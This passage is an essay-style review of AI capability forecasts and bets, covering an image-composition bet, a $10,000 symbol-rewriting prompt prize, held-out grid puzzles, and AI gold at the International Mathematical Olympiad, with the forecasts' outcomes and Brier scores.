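| Imagen, September 2022 | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Imagen, September 2022 | Surge AI's raters | No | Yes | Split | No | No | 1 |
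| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Surge AI's raters | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | The person who ran the test | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Gwern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The January 2024 test came closest to a disputed win. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right. Three correct pictures can be enough to win if each is for a different prompt, but nine of DALL-E 3's were of the cat and two were of the farmer. More tries at the llama and the raven would probably not have helped, since no picture had the bell or the key anywhere near the right place. Midjourney, a rival model, got none of its 50 right.

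On the fox prompt, DALL-E 3 nearly got the third pass it needed. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut instead of being held. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who had not seen the prompt described the red at its mouth as a cherry or a tongue. Edwin Chen, who led the test at Surge AI, marked both pictures as failures, although he was confident that a model would win the bet by 2025.

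His ruling also decided a set of forecasts. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win to Chen's satisfaction that year. The community forecast on Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without staking money, stood at 90%. Alexander reports a figure of 62% from prediction markets. These are the only explicit probabilities about the bet, and both favoured an AI success that did not come in time. Their Brier scores were 0.81 and 0.38. Some traders were furious with Chen, but he had already shown how strict he was by the time the Metaculus question opened.

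Later in 2024, a model probably did pass. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a December LessWrong post, gave Google's Imagen 3 four passes, with at most four pictures per prompt instead of ten. Alexander later judged the pictures more strictly. He thought the fox still had no lipstick, but he counted three passes, which was enough. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its end.

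The first clear success came on 1 June 2025, the date set for the test. GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, produced pictures for all five prompts, each on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Gwern was not neutral on the wider question, having argued in *Image scaling works* that another model already seemed likely to avoid most of DALL-E 2's faults. Some readers thought the basketball was orange, and others complained that the dark lines in the stained glass did not join up as real leading would. Even if both pictures failed, the other three would be enough for Alexander to win.

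Vitor conceded, and said he would have won a two-year bet. The record supports this, since nobody reported a pass between DALL-E 3's failure in January 2024 and September 2024, when a reader claimed one for Imagen without posting the pictures. Alexander's forecast of "a few months" was also wrong, but he won because the deadline was much later.

Alexander's early claim went wrong mainly because he judged his own bet, on altered prompts, and resolved the close calls in his own favour. Outside judges corrected that, but they may have been too strict. If Imagen 3 deserved its three passes, the official record dates the achievement about six months late. Disputes like this can change who wins a bet that ends close to the date of the achievement, as with later arguments over what counts as gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

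### Was the failure inherent?

The doubters of 2022 held that better versions of the same technology would not fix the problem. Alexander reports that some commenters thought it would take an entirely new approach, because existing models only matched patterns. GPT-4o's results are strong evidence against the idea that such prompts were out of reach. A model that got each picture right only 6.7% of the time would have an even chance under the bet's rules, but it would get five out of five on the first try less than once in 500,000 attempts.

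In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, his reply of July 2025, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but argued that GPT-4o may have effectively seen the answers. The prompts had been published years earlier and could have entered the training data, and a company could have trained its model on variants of them. Memorising the five prompts would not, however, explain success on other prompts. Alexander told readers that he had tried others of similar difficulty and that models did about as well. One reader got a good stained-glass picture of an elephant in mascara holding a football above its head in a waiting room. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o got a nightclub scene right, in which a scientist held a blue frisbee and a red basketball rested on it.

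It is harder to say whether the old method would have been enough. DALL-E 2 used diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Readers of Alexander's post pointed to reports that GPT-4o instead produces a picture as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes text. If so, part of the improvement may have come from a change of method, which some doubters had said would be necessary. But Imagen 3 is a diffusion model, and by Alexander's count it passed enough prompts to win the bet, so diffusion had not reached its limit with DALL-E 2.

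Marcus mainly argued that success on five prompts does not amount to mastery of composition, the word Alexander had used. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, in order: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. All three errors are closer to what such things normally look like, as DALL-E 2's errors had been. GPT-4o also failed one of Alexander's own prompts, which combined a fox in lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key, by putting the raven nearly an arm's length from the fox's neck.

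Marcus is right that the bet could not establish mastery, but his examples do not show that GPT-4o lacked composition altogether. Some of its errors may have come from drawing rather than composition. Readers found that it nearly always drew clocks with the hands at about ten past ten, whatever time they asked for. When one reader asked for code to draw a watch at 3:20, the hands were still wrong but no longer at ten past ten, and the accompanying text suggested that the code was meant to show the right time. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, so these tests are weak evidence of what image models get wrong today.

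Marcus thinks the limits are built into language models, and he predicted that people would still find counterexamples easily at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, which could serve as a threshold, but he did not define "easily" or give a probability.

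## A $10,000 prize on a symbol-rewriting puzzle, April 2024

In early April 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin posted a claim on Twitter under the heading "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". His claim was more exact than Marcus's, which left open how easily people would have to find counterexamples. Taelin used "GPTs" to mean language models that use the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind GPT-4 and its rivals. The Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* reproduces his post. He wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute, that every existing AI failed, and that this proved GPTs could not reason beyond their training data. He then offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong, and somebody did within days.

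### The puzzle

The puzzle, A::B, has four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. (Taelin called them tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens into which software cuts a model's text.) A problem is a row of these symbols, and solving it means rewriting neighbours until no rule applies. Taelin, in *GPTs dumb*, gives four rules:

- A# #A becomes nothing.
- B# #B becomes nothing.
- A# #B becomes #B A#.
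- B# #A becomes #A B#.

Two neighboring symbols change only when their # signs face each other. If their letters are the same, both symbols vanish, and if the letters differ, the symbols swap places. The row in the original post has seven symbols and takes seven steps to solve. The pair about to change is in bold.

| Steps done | Row | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A# B# **B# #A** B# #A #B | Swap |
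| 1 | A# **B# #A** B# B# #A #B | Swap |
| 2 | **A# #A** B# B# B# #A #B | Vanish |
| 3 | B# B# **B# #A** #B | Swap |
| 4 | B# B# #A **B# #B** | Vanish |
| 5 | B# **B# #A** | Swap |
| 6 | **B# #A** B# | Swap |
| 7 | #A B# B# | No rule applies |

The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. Each symbol has its # on one side only, so it can't belong to two facing pairs at once, and rewriting one pair leaves the others intact.

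A problem can take no more steps than the number of symbols that move right times the number that move left. A# and B# only move right, and #A and #B only move left, so any two symbols meet at most once. The maximum is 6 × 6 = 36 steps for 12 symbols and 10 × 10 = 100 for 20.

### From seven symbols to twelve

Many readers took the seven-symbol row as the challenge. On the contest page, *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin replied that it was only an example. He admitted that his "original statement was absolutely wrong" and that GPTs could obviously solve problems of that length, and he set the prize problem at 12 symbols. He also predicted that "no GPT will ever tackle 20-token instances without using a code interpreter".

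| Symbols | Possible rows | Average steps | Most steps | Taelin's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16,384 | About 3 | 12 | GPTs can solve these |
| 12 | 16.8 million | About 6 | 36 | $10,000 for a prompt that works |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | About 13 | 100 | No GPT ever will |

Taelin changed the task after people had started on it, and some accused him of moving the goalposts, but the new version was a better test. There are only 16,384 possible rows of seven symbols, so a model could in principle look up the answer in a list, and a single row is weak evidence of how reliably a model solves them. The new task was also not much harder than the old example, which happens to need seven steps, while a row of 12 symbols needs six on average.

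Entrants staked nothing, so the prize was not a bet with odds. Treated as a bet, putting up $10,000 against nothing would break even only if failure were certain, and Taelin was not certain. When asked whether he was confident that nobody would win, he answered "Actually not!" and said he had chosen 12 symbols to make a solution possible. He also told entrants not to ask him to bet. His loss therefore has no Brier score and cannot count as a surprise in the sense used here, even though the original post said "NEVER".

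### The terms of the prize

Entrants had to write a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens and pick a transformer model that was already public. The model then received the prompt and a random 12-symbol row, and had to give the final row in a single reply of up to 32,000 tokens. It could not run code, use the internet or be trained on the puzzle. Almost anything else was allowed, and Taelin told entrants they could include papers, code and worked examples, offer the model money, or threaten its friends.

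The prize would go to the earliest prompt that succeeded on 45 of 50 rows. Entrants first posted a hash (a short string computed from the prompt's text), then revealed the prompt itself at the deadline. The hash proved that the prompt existed when the hash was posted, without showing the prompt to rivals.

Entrants could submit as many prompts as they liked, so one could pass by luck. A prompt that works 80% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting at least 45 out of 50. Among 20 such prompts, at least one will probably pass. A narrow win would therefore be weak evidence that a prompt is 90% reliable, but overwhelming evidence against the claim that AI would "never" solve the puzzle.

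### The win and the second prize

The contest was open by 7 April 2024, when Meta-Sean (2024) created an entry for Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model. The deadline was 10 April. Taelin announced that "the challenge has been beaten" and named the winner as Bob, who posts on X as futuristfrog. The announcement is undated, but by 11 April entrants were comparing results for a second prize announced with it. A newsletter, *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, reports that the prize was won within 48 hours and that entrants raised the best models' scores from about 10% to above 90% in that time.

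Traders on the prediction market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* reported that the solution used Opus. One who had read the prompt called it "comically long and verbose".

The second prize was $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved at least 10 of 12 rows of varying difficulty. It went to the user choltha, who also ran Opus and credited the prompt largely to another entrant, aniemerg. The 12 answers cost $2.76, or 23 cents each, and averaged under 1,300 tokens.

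A cheaper entry lost because its author ran the evaluation too late. It got 11 out of 12 for $1.85, using the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. So a model more than a year old could already solve the puzzle when Taelin wrote that no GPT ever would.

The near misses show that the prompt was only part of the reason, since the model also had to follow it accurately enough. One entry solved eight rows and got one wrong, but ran out of space on the other three because its model could write only 4,096 tokens per reply. Choltha spent a long time trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, to do the task, but it solved only some rows and never reached ten out of 12.

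### Why the prompts worked

When models failed, they often rewrote pairs that no rule covers. One commenter on Taelin's page tried a prompt on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and saw it replace A# A#, where the # signs do not face each other. Reshetnikov (2024) posted an essay by Claude 3 Opus about its own attempts, which lists much the same mistake and adds that the model carried on after an error without detecting it. Models' explanations of their own failures are not reliable, but this one fits what people saw. Entrants got the same model to solve the puzzle that week, although the essay suggests that the failures might reflect "inherent limitations" of the architecture.

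A small error rate per step is enough to make a long calculation fail. Suppose each step has the same chance of being right and the model never corrects a mistake. To solve 90% of six-step problems, it must get 98.3% of steps right, rising to 99.7% for 36 steps and 99.9% for 100 steps. The prompts had to make each step easy enough for the model to reach that accuracy.

They did this mainly by making the model write out the whole row after every change, much as the staged prompts for multiplication had made models write out the running total.

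A fixed format reduced the errors further. The prompt that won the second prize numbered the symbols and told the model to keep each number with its symbol as the row changed. For every pair, the model had to state whether it stayed the same, swapped or vanished. These steps make it harder for the model to skip a symbol or copy one twice. Meta-Sean instead wrote the rules as a computer function for the model to carry out in text, after urging it to "surpass your limits right here right now".

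Worked examples showed the model a correct solution from start to finish. The original question had one three-step example. An 8,000-token prompt had room for much longer examples, including cases where models tended to go wrong.

The symbols may also have caused trouble. A trader on *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* suspected the tokeniser was the problem and replaced the four symbols with the letters A, B, C and D. With some extra instructions, GPT-4 then made only one mistake. The GPT-4 entry that solved 11 of 12 rows also replaced the symbols. Neither trial tested the new symbols separately from the rest of the prompt, so it's unclear how much they helped.

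### What a model does, what it can do, and what it could ever do

Taelin's original post ran together three claims that need different evidence.

The post was right that models' default performance, meaning how well they did when people simply asked, was poor in April 2024. An ordinary user could not have relied on a chatbot for this kind of task.

The contest tested elicited performance, the best that people could get out of a model. This can be far higher than a model's performance without such help, as the rise from about 10% to over 90% with no change to the models shows. As with the multiplication prompts, it is fair to ask whether the credit belongs to the model or to the person who wrote the prompt. But Taelin compared the puzzle to long division, which children learn from a teacher who shows them the method. His rules let entrants teach the model in the same way, although most children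 would need far less than 8,000 tokens of instructions to learn to swap pairs of symbols.

Taelin's claim about architecture was much stronger. He argued that the transformer architecture made the puzzle intractable for GPTs "no matter how much you scale them", and that GPTs would never manage the long chains of reasoning that hard theorems require. Failures with a simple prompt are weak evidence for this, because a better prompt may exist, but a single reliable success refutes it for problems of the length solved. Taelin accepted the result for 12 symbols, but he had already written that a win would not show that GPTs could solve the puzzle in general.

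Default test setups can still understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. The standard test software dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost what it had seen and done earlier in a game. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the score tripled.

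### Prizes as a way to search for prompts

An open prize is a cheap way to find out what a model can be made to do. For $12,500, Taelin got many people, including some who knew tricks he did not, to try different models, formats and notations at the same time. He didn't have to judge their ideas in advance, because a short program could check any answer.

In 2026 an Alignment Forum post, *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, asked readers to get Claude Opus 4.6 to do a piece of Ancient Greek homework correctly, but barred people who knew Greek from entering. Entrants therefore could not tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas anyone working on A::B could score a prompt and improve it. According to *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, nothing worked on Opus 4.6, but its successor, Opus 4.7, got the homework right at the first attempt.

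An unclaimed prize is thus much weaker evidence than a claimed one. The model may be unable to do the task, but it may also be that too few people tried, or that those who did had too little time or could not recognise success. Even a real failure by one model does not show that the next one will fail.

### Do 20 symbols make a difference?

Taelin's fallback claim allowed for better prompts but not for much longer problems. A row of 20 symbols takes about 13 steps on average, roughly twice as many as a row of 12, and each row takes longer to write out. If the answers for the second prize grew in proportion, they would run to perhaps 4,000 or 5,000 tokens. Some models in 2024 could not write that much in one reply, so they might have failed a test for lack of space.

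The Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* set a harder test than the prize did. It required rows of at least 20 symbols and Taelin's original wording, with only the row changed. GPT-5 would therefore have to succeed without a specially written prompt, at a length where Taelin thought no prompt could work. The rules forbade outside tools and left the market's creator to decide whether GPT-5 was consistent enough. One trader doubted that the original wording would be enough, given how elaborate the winning prompt had been. Most were more optimistic, and the market stood at 78% in January 2025 and 79% in July, the month before OpenAI released GPT-5.

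The traders had good reason for this, because reasoning models do by default much of what the winners had to spell out in their prompts. Developers train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, and this training rewards working in careful steps. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 100 kinds of computer-generated problem, from algebra to games, without worked examples. On the hard settings, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.5% and 59.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong general model, scored 40.3%.

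Models still had trouble with longer problems. In the same experiments, DeepSeek-R1's score on algorithmic problems fell by 28% between the easy and hard settings. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) built tasks that are easy but tedious for people, and found that leading models, including reasoning models, could not solve any of them once they were made large enough. This supports a modest version of Taelin's view, that a model which can follow a rule may still fail if it has to apply the rule often enough, but it does not support a permanent limit at 20 symbols.

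That limit very probably no longer holds, since GPT-5 could multiply reliably when it reasoned at length, and multiplication also takes many small steps in a row. Taelin's wider prediction about hard theorems has turned out even worse. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century, after a prompt that told it not to give up. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes an OpenAI model that solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each, all of which had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

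In 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a transformer with a published design, was already close to OpenAI's o3-mini on the generated problems. This matters because Taelin's claim was about transformers, and he could object that OpenAI does not publish the full design of its models. His contest excluded models whose architecture was unclear.

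## Eight stone-arrangement puzzles, 2023 to 2024

Taelin had to restate his puzzle after people had started work on it. A smaller test, begun a few months earlier, had a fixed threshold, and its author kept most of the puzzles private. It started in the comments under *2023 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts compiled by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. She and Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, disagreed about whether language models would still fail at easy arrangement puzzles at the end of 2024. Neither staked any money.

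### A prompt for 20 words

One forecast in the collection was Taylor's own. It concerned a prompt from another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, that asks for a sequence of exactly 20 words. A word must appear twice in a row in exactly two places, and three times in a row in exactly two others. "Go go stop stop run run run sit sit sit" followed by any ten other words, all different, is a correct answer. Taylor wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if a model solved this exact prompt by July 2025, but that "something nearby that's easy for humans" would probably remain unsolved.

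Christiano tried the prompt on GPT-4. It first gave letters instead of words, then a sequence of 18 words, and got the answer right only after he corrected both mistakes. On a second try, GPT-4 filled the gaps with placeholders such as "unique8". Christiano at first said only that he was not satisfied and that it should try harder, and it gave nonsensical explanations of what might be wrong. When he pointed out that "unique8" is not a word, it fixed the problem immediately.

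He concluded that GPT-4 mainly lacked persistence. He expected that more training, or a standing instruction to persist, would make it keep thinking "until its answer is stable on reflection". OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to do roughly that.

### Setting the threshold

Taylor also posted a harder puzzle, a 3 × 3 grid in which all four corners had to be different. GPT-4 filled the corners with A, A, A and B, and its answer wrongly described them as distinct. It corrected the grid when Christiano pointed out the error, but he counted the attempt as a failure, and Taylor agreed that a model should have to succeed without such help. Another reader then wrote a prompt with which GPT-4 solved both the 20-word task and the 3 × 3 grid. Taylor tried the same prompt on three puzzles she had not posted, and GPT-4 solved one.

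Christiano encouraged her to keep a handful of puzzles private, and she raised the number to seven. She forecast that the best language model at the end of 2024 would probably solve fewer than four of the eight, counting the public one. The forecast has no Brier score because she said "probably" instead of giving a numerical probability.

She did say how much a success would change her mind. She might conclude that language models were advancing 1.6 times as fast in the short term as she would otherwise have thought. At that pace, an advance that she expected to take 16 months would take ten. The update was modest because she regarded the puzzles as some of the easiest things that models still failed at. (Her more confident forecast in the exchange was about a Zelda video game.)

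Christiano put a probability on a puzzle of his own, which GPT-4 had failed. One row and one column of a 4 × 4 grid must each repeat a single letter four times, a second column must contain the same letter three times, and every other row and column must have four different letters. This is one solution:

```
A A A A
A B C D
A B D E
A B E C
```

The uniform row and column cross, so they must share a letter, here A. Each remaining row then already contains an A, so the letter that appears three times in the second column must be different. Christiano gave a 70% chance that a system built on a language model would solve this puzzle by the end of 2024, and he was willing to use held-out puzzles of similar complexity instead.

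### What o1 got right and wrong

Taylor gave the eight puzzles to o1, and it solved seven. In each puzzle, the solver must arrange stones in up to six colours: red, green, blue, yellow, white and black. In the table, "neighbours" are stones next to each other horizontally or vertically.

| Puzzle | Grid | Conditions | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | Exactly one row and one column of a single colour; all colours different in every other row and column, and in the corners | Solved |
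| 2 | 4 × 4 | Four matching stones in the centre; colours alternate around the edge | Failed |
| 3 | 4 × 4 | No black or white stone has a coloured neighbour; no stones that touch diagonally match | Solved |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | A 3 × 3 ring of one colour around a stone of another; no matching neighbours elsewhere | Solved |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | Each row alternates between black or white stones and coloured ones; no matching neighbours | Solved |
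| 6 | 5 × 5 | A row, a column and a 2 × 2 square of a single colour each; four different corners | Solved |
| 7 | 4 × 4 | No colour appears twice in a row around the edge | Solved |
| 8 | 4 × 4 | At least one black stone; every stone diagonal to a black one is black; no matching neighbours | Solved |

For the eighth puzzle, o1 gave this grid, in which K is black and B is blue:

```
K R K G
B K Y K
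K W K R
G K B K
```

It meets all three conditions:

- **At least one black stone:** there are eight.
- **Diagonals:** the black stones are first and third in the odd rows, and second and fourth in the even rows. A diagonal step from any of them leads to another.
- **Neighbours:** every neighbour of a black stone is a different colour, and every neighbour of a coloured or white stone is black, so no neighbours match.

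The puzzle is stricter than it looks. One black stone forces its diagonal neighbours to be black, then theirs, until black covers half the grid like the dark squares of a chessboard. The other half can't contain any black, because adjacent stones would then match. A randomly coloured grid would meet all the conditions about once in 3.6 million tries.

Other puzzles were easier to pass. A random grid would pass the seventh about 11% of the time. On the third, o1 avoided the restriction on black and white stones by using neither colour.

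The only failure was on the second puzzle. Taylor said that o1's first answer was not exactly what she had asked for, explained "alternate" more fully, and let it try again. Both answers are below, next to a grid that works if "alternate" means two colours take turns all the way round.

```
First answer    Second answer    Correct grid
R G B Y         R G R G          R G R G
K K K W         K K K B          G K K R
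W K K K         W K K Y          R K K G
Y B G R         K W Y B          G R G R
```

All three answers have four black stones in the centre. In the first, the edge runs through all six colours in order and then repeats them. That is a defensible reading of a vague word. o1 later used the same edge to solve the seventh puzzle, which required only that no colour appear twice in a row. In the second answer, red and green alternate along the top, but the right-hand side switches to blue and yellow, followed by white and black. The model alternated colours locally but did not keep to one pair.

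Taylor conceded that Christiano had expected this result and she had not. If the eight puzzles replace his letter grid, as he had allowed, his 70% forecast came true and has a Brier score of 0.09.

### Held-out problems and other safeguards

A held-out problem is one that its author keeps private so that it can't enter a model's training data. Privacy prevents the kind of dispute that followed the composition bet, whose prompts had long been public. A model could not have found seven of Taylor's eight puzzles on the web. Privacy also stops people from tuning a prompt to the exact puzzles, as they could with the 20-word task.

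The puzzles were not completely secret, since Taylor had already given three private puzzles to GPT-4 through ChatGPT, which at least put the questions on OpenAI's servers. Held-out problems also become much less useful once their author publishes them, because later models may train on them. Taelin's contest avoided both difficulties by generating random rows for each test. Another solution is that of ForecastBench, which tests forecasting by having models estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. As Epoch AI points out, this removes the risk that the answers are in the training data.

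The numerical threshold mattered as much as the secrecy, because Taylor had named four correct answers as the dividing line in advance and could not decide after seeing the results that five or six were unimpressive. Even if three of o1's seven passes had been mistakes, it would still have reached four. Taylor was the only grader, but this matters little because all seven grids meet the written conditions, and any bias from her forecast would have pushed her towards failing them.

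Eight puzzles still provide little evidence of how reliable o1 was. A score of seven out of eight is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to almost 100% on puzzles of this kind. Taylor also chose the puzzles and judged for herself that they were similarly difficult. GPT-4's answers to the 20-word prompt had varied from run to run, so repeated trials of each puzzle would have been useful.

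The result is also only moderate evidence about whose view of AI progress was better. If Taylor had given a 35% chance to a score of four or more and Christiano had given 70%, the success would have been twice as likely on his view as on hers. Someone who initially found the two views equally plausible should then end up about 67% confident in Christiano's. These figures are only illustrative, since Taylor gave no probability and Christiano's 70% was for one puzzle. A bet with money at stake would have required them to agree on odds for the same event.

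### Would any easy task remain?

Taylor's forecast about the 20-word prompt was harder to settle. o1 solved the prompt itself, which she had said would not surprise her, but she had also predicted that something similar would remain unsolved. In *2025 in AI predictions* she marked the forecast false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, "especially from reasoning models". She conceded more than she had to, because one easy puzzle of the same kind that still defeated every model in July 2025 would have made her right, and nobody can test every such puzzle.

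Christiano had tried to make that sort of claim testable by limiting the search. He "wildly" guessed a 50% chance that by the end of 2024 Taylor would be unable to design, with an hour of tinkering, a similar task that was easy for people but hard for the best public AI agent. A task counted as easy if at least 5% of college graduates could do it within five minutes, so Taylor could win with a puzzle that most graduates would fail. The failure on alternating colours suggests that she might have found such a task, but one failed puzzle does not show that the best agent would usually fail it.

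Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve* was a market on a similar question, with no limit on how long people could search for a task. "Yes" meant that at the end of 2024 people would know of at least one task that most humans could do and no language model could, so traders who doubted AI bought "Yes". The price stood at 95%, with 37 traders.

The rules were meant to give people and the model the same help. A task counted if most literate people aged 12 to 70 could probably do it after an hour's training with an expert, using only pen and paper. The model could have the best prompt anyone could find, but no code or internet access. The market's creator suggested that solving three of five problems would count as success.

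The creator also let people set a higher standard than that threshold by building it into the task, for example by asking for ten correct sudokus in a row. A model that solves 90% of easy sudokus gets ten in a row only 35% of the time. One trader said such unreliability mattered in practice because their company needed at least 99% accuracy in interpreting date ranges, and language models managed 80% at most.

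The evidence favours "Yes", whatever the creator's ruling. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 85% or higher* describes SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions on which people scored 83.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored 62.4%. The test doesn't perfectly match the market's rules, which allow a specially written prompt, but the scores suggest that AI still hadn't solved an easy kind of text problem after the deadline. The 95% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0025 if the answer is "Yes" and 0.90 if it is "No".

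This is compatible with Taylor's defeat, because reasoning models can suddenly become good at one family of problems while others remain difficult. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* describes how reasoning models quickly saturated some mathematics benchmarks when they arrived, and argues that there are still plenty of things AI systems can't do.

The doubters did win a related market. Ngo, whose 20-word prompt started the discussion, predicted that before 2026 AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved "No" on 17 January 2026. The price had been 14% at one point before the deadline, which gives a Brier score of 0.02. One trader had put the chance at about 15%. The trader noted that models completed around half of a set of tasks lasting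 4 to 15 minutes, but that Ngo's claim depended on their worst performance, not their average.

The creator of the text-task market opened another on Manifold, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, with the same rules and a deadline at the end of 2026. In 2025, traders gave a 64% chance that people would know of such a task at the deadline. Someone proposed giving the model a password and telling it to keep the password secret. The creator rejected this as a test of gullibility rather than reasoning, and added that most people would give up the password for $10,000.

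## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students that tests things very few people can do, unlike the text-task markets, which were about things most people can do. Each country sends up to six contestants, who get three problems a day for two days and have four and a half hours each day to solve them with pen and paper. A complete proof earns seven points, for a maximum score of 42, and a right answer without a proof earns little or nothing.

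Gold medals go to roughly the top twelfth of contestants, which in recent years has meant solving four or five problems, according to Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. The cutoff was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so forecasting gold partly means guessing how hard that year's problems will be.

The contest attracted forecasters because it avoids much of the trouble with earlier bets. The problems are new each year, so a model built beforehand cannot have seen them, and experienced markers grade the proofs. The IMO Grand Challenge, a public call to build an AI that wins gold, also gave them a ready-made question to bet on.

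### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In November 2021 Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, looked for a prediction on which they clearly disagreed. They settled on whether an AI would win gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, as Christiano (2022) describes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contestants' time limits. The two men staked no money. Christiano gave Yudkowsky a chance to raise his figure, then treated it as exactly 16%.

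Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions. He chose that problem by a rule so that nobody could dispute the choice afterwards. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), in which case it would be problem 3. Software can often solve geometry and some algebra problems by brute calculation, so a problem of that kind may be easy for a machine even if it is hard for students.

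He thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem because it would have four tries, and the problems might suit machines in one of those years. A commenter who had won silver in 2016 and sat on the jury of a similar contest thought the gap between the two probabilities should be much wider. The commenter cited the 2015 contest, in which two geometry problems and two others could be approached with mechanical methods and a fifth was easy. A specialised program might have scored 35 that year without coming close to solving problem 6.

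In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and domain experts about the chance of AI reaching gold, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

Traders on Manifold were far more optimistic. A commenter under Christiano's post had set up a market on the bet, and early on one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought 58% was far too high but complained that the purchase would tie up play money for years. A price can stay wrong when the deadline is distant partly because traders can usually find something that pays off sooner.

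### From silver to 82%, and down again

In July 2024 Google announced that its systems had scored 28 points on that year's problems, which earned silver and was one point short of gold. The systems solved four problems but took two to three days to do so. One of them, AlphaProof, writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Christiano had said in advance that silver would not count as a win for Yudkowsky.

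Confidence that an AI would win gold rose as reasoning models arrived. By about February 2025, the price on Manifold's market for the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, had reached 82%. Some traders wanted to settle the market at once by giving OpenAI's new o3-mini the 2024 problems. Others objected that a model built after a contest may have trained on the solutions. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest could now count.

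In March 2025 researchers gave leading language models the problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest similar to the IMO in format and difficulty, and the models scored below 5%. Many of these models were good at competitions that ask only for a number. Traders suggested that developers had trained them on problems with short answers, so the models had learned shortcuts that fail when a grader reads the whole argument. Shortly afterwards, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% on the same contest.

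A second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. Its probability was 69% when it had 142 traders and 52% when it had 216, at some point after early April.

### The week before the announcement

The contest took place in Australia in July 2025. Once the problems were public, MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave them to publicly available models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 13 of 42 points (about 31%). Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, got five points (11.9%).

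The odds on Manifold that an AI would win gold fell before the announcement. One commenter said they were 50% a week before and about 26% just before, and attributed the drop to the lack of news that any company was trying. Another remembered odds of about 40%.

On Saturday 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. The market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet jumped to 93%. Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems the following Monday. Christiano accepted the result, and Manifold resolved the market to "Yes".

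Outsiders could not see either model before the announcements, so traders were looking at released products, which lag behind what a laboratory has running internally. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had taken "a research idea few believed in" and achieved a result that even fewer had thought possible. Their model worked on a problem for hours, while o1 had worked for seconds, and OpenAI did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them.

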